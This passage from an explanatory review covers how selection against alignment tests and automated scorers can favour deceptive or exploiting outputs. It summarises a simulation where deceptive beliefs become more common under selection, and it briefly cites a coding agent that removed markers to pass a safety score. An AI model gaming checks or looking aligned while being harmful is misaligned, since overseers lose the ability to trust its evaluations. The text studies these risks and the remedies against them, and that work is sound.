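Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, used a mathematical model to study what happens when developers repeatedly build new models from those that do best on alignment tests. The populations are invented, so the results are not observations of real systems.

Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value, which can be good or bad for the world, and an "alignment signal", which is how good it looks on a test. A deceptive belief has a negative value and a positive signal. Softmax selection on the test scores picks the parents. If values and signals follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero with correlation $\rho$, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

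$$\frac{1}{4}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs, meaning those that look good but are harmful, is 25% when $\rho=0$ and about 10% when $\rho=0.8$. In the simulation with $\rho=0$, the share after selection averaged 34.7%, because selection removed beliefs that looked bad and kept those that looked good, whether or not they were harmful. With perfect correlation ($\rho=1$), no deceptive beliefs remained.

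The average final test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 across correlations, while average true value ranged from −0.03 with no correlation to 0.40 with perfect correlation. An evaluator who saw only the test scores couldn't have told the good populations from the bad ones.

Eicher then drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. Under strong selection, adding mutation raised the average test score from 0.698 to 0.962. True value stayed slightly negative, and with mutation it was lower under strong selection than under weak selection (−0.083 against −0.058). Eicher also reports that when the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, 31.8% ended up deceptive. The comparison overstates the effect of selection, because the 31.8% also includes beliefs from the other clusters that happened to be harmful but looked good.

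Some remedies worked only in combination. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 when done alone. Gradually improving the correlation between signal and value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but lowered test scores. Combining both with mutation cut the share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with almost no change in test scores. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three were necessary. The simulation also assumes that evaluators get better at recognising harm, which is the difficult part in practice.

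### Why safety scores are vulnerable

A safety score usually measures whether a scorer detects a problem. A search can therefore raise the score by making outputs safer or by making problems harder to detect, as the coding agent did when it removed the markers. Jon and Bojar cite earlier research showing that neural translation metrics often miss wrong numbers and lost negations, which are small errors that can matter a great deal. A safety judge with the same weakness could pass medical advice with a wrong dose or a missing "not".

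Adding a task score can make this worse. Suppose a search requires a safety score of at least 0.9 and then picks the candidate with the best task score. A candidate that exploits a flaw in the safety judge meets the threshold without the real caution that might lower its task score. The search may then pick it over candidates that are actually safe.

In none of the cases above did a search exploit a safety judge's score, so the argument that one could is based on searches that exploited other scores. That argument still adds to the doubts about Wan and colleagues' tweet results, because the same scorer guided the search and evaluated its results. Researchers also use evolutionary search deliberately to look for unsafe outputs, so that developers can fix the weaknesses it finds.

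### How well the remedies work

A held-out scorer is good at revealing exploitation. Evolving for QE raised the average QE score from 0.244 to 0.555, which would have looked like a success without UniTE, the held-out scorer. But a held-out scorer doesn't prevent exploitation, and it may share the fitness score's flaws. It also stops being independent if researchers keep using it to choose between runs.

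Combining scorers can prevent some of the damage, but only if the scorers differ from one another. When Jon and Bojar evolved translations for QE and CMT20 together, the average UniTE score was 0.348. Adding BLEU raised it to 0.395. BLEU doesn't measure meaning, and evolving for it alone barely changed the translations. Without a human reference, it gives higher scores to candidates that resemble the initial 40 versions, so it probably limited strange wording. It could also penalize a translation that was unusual but better.

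The combination had a modest advantage over choosing the best of 40. UniTE scores rose for 43% of sentences and fell for 35%, a difference of about 12 sentences that could be due to chance. Of the four held-out metrics, two rose on average and two fell slightly. These results are evidence that combining different kinds of scorers can limit the damage, but weaker evidence that evolution improved the translations.

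Hard checks offer the strongest protection where they are possible. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that passing a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting a result, but only in fields that have one. Someone also has to make sure the check measures the right thing. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves that job to the mathematician, along with interpreting the results. In an agent's environment, a program can check whether money left an account, ideally using records the agent cannot edit, but it can't easily check whether the agent gave reckless advice.

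Google Research's *AI as a research partner* calls for a domain expert to certify any result that no program can confirm. Reviewers should look especially at the winning candidates, because selection makes exploits more common among them. Many of the recorded exploits were easy to recognise, such as a nonsensical sentence or a pile of overlapping points, but a fluent travel plan with one dangerous step would be harder to catch. Small reviews also leave a lot of uncertainty, because finding no faults in 50 winning outputs is still compatible with a fault rate of almost 6%.

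The QE results suggest that stopping early could help by limiting how far a search can drift. Picking the best of the initial 40 versions, before any evolution, raised the UniTE score slightly, while running 300 generations lowered it sharply. Jon and Bojar didn't test any stopping points in between. With the three combined metrics, they plotted the progress of two sentences. Fitness rose for both, but UniTE ended lower for one and rose for the other, so stopping early would have given up a real gain on the second sentence. A held-out score could help researchers choose when to stop, but they would then need another one to measure the final result.
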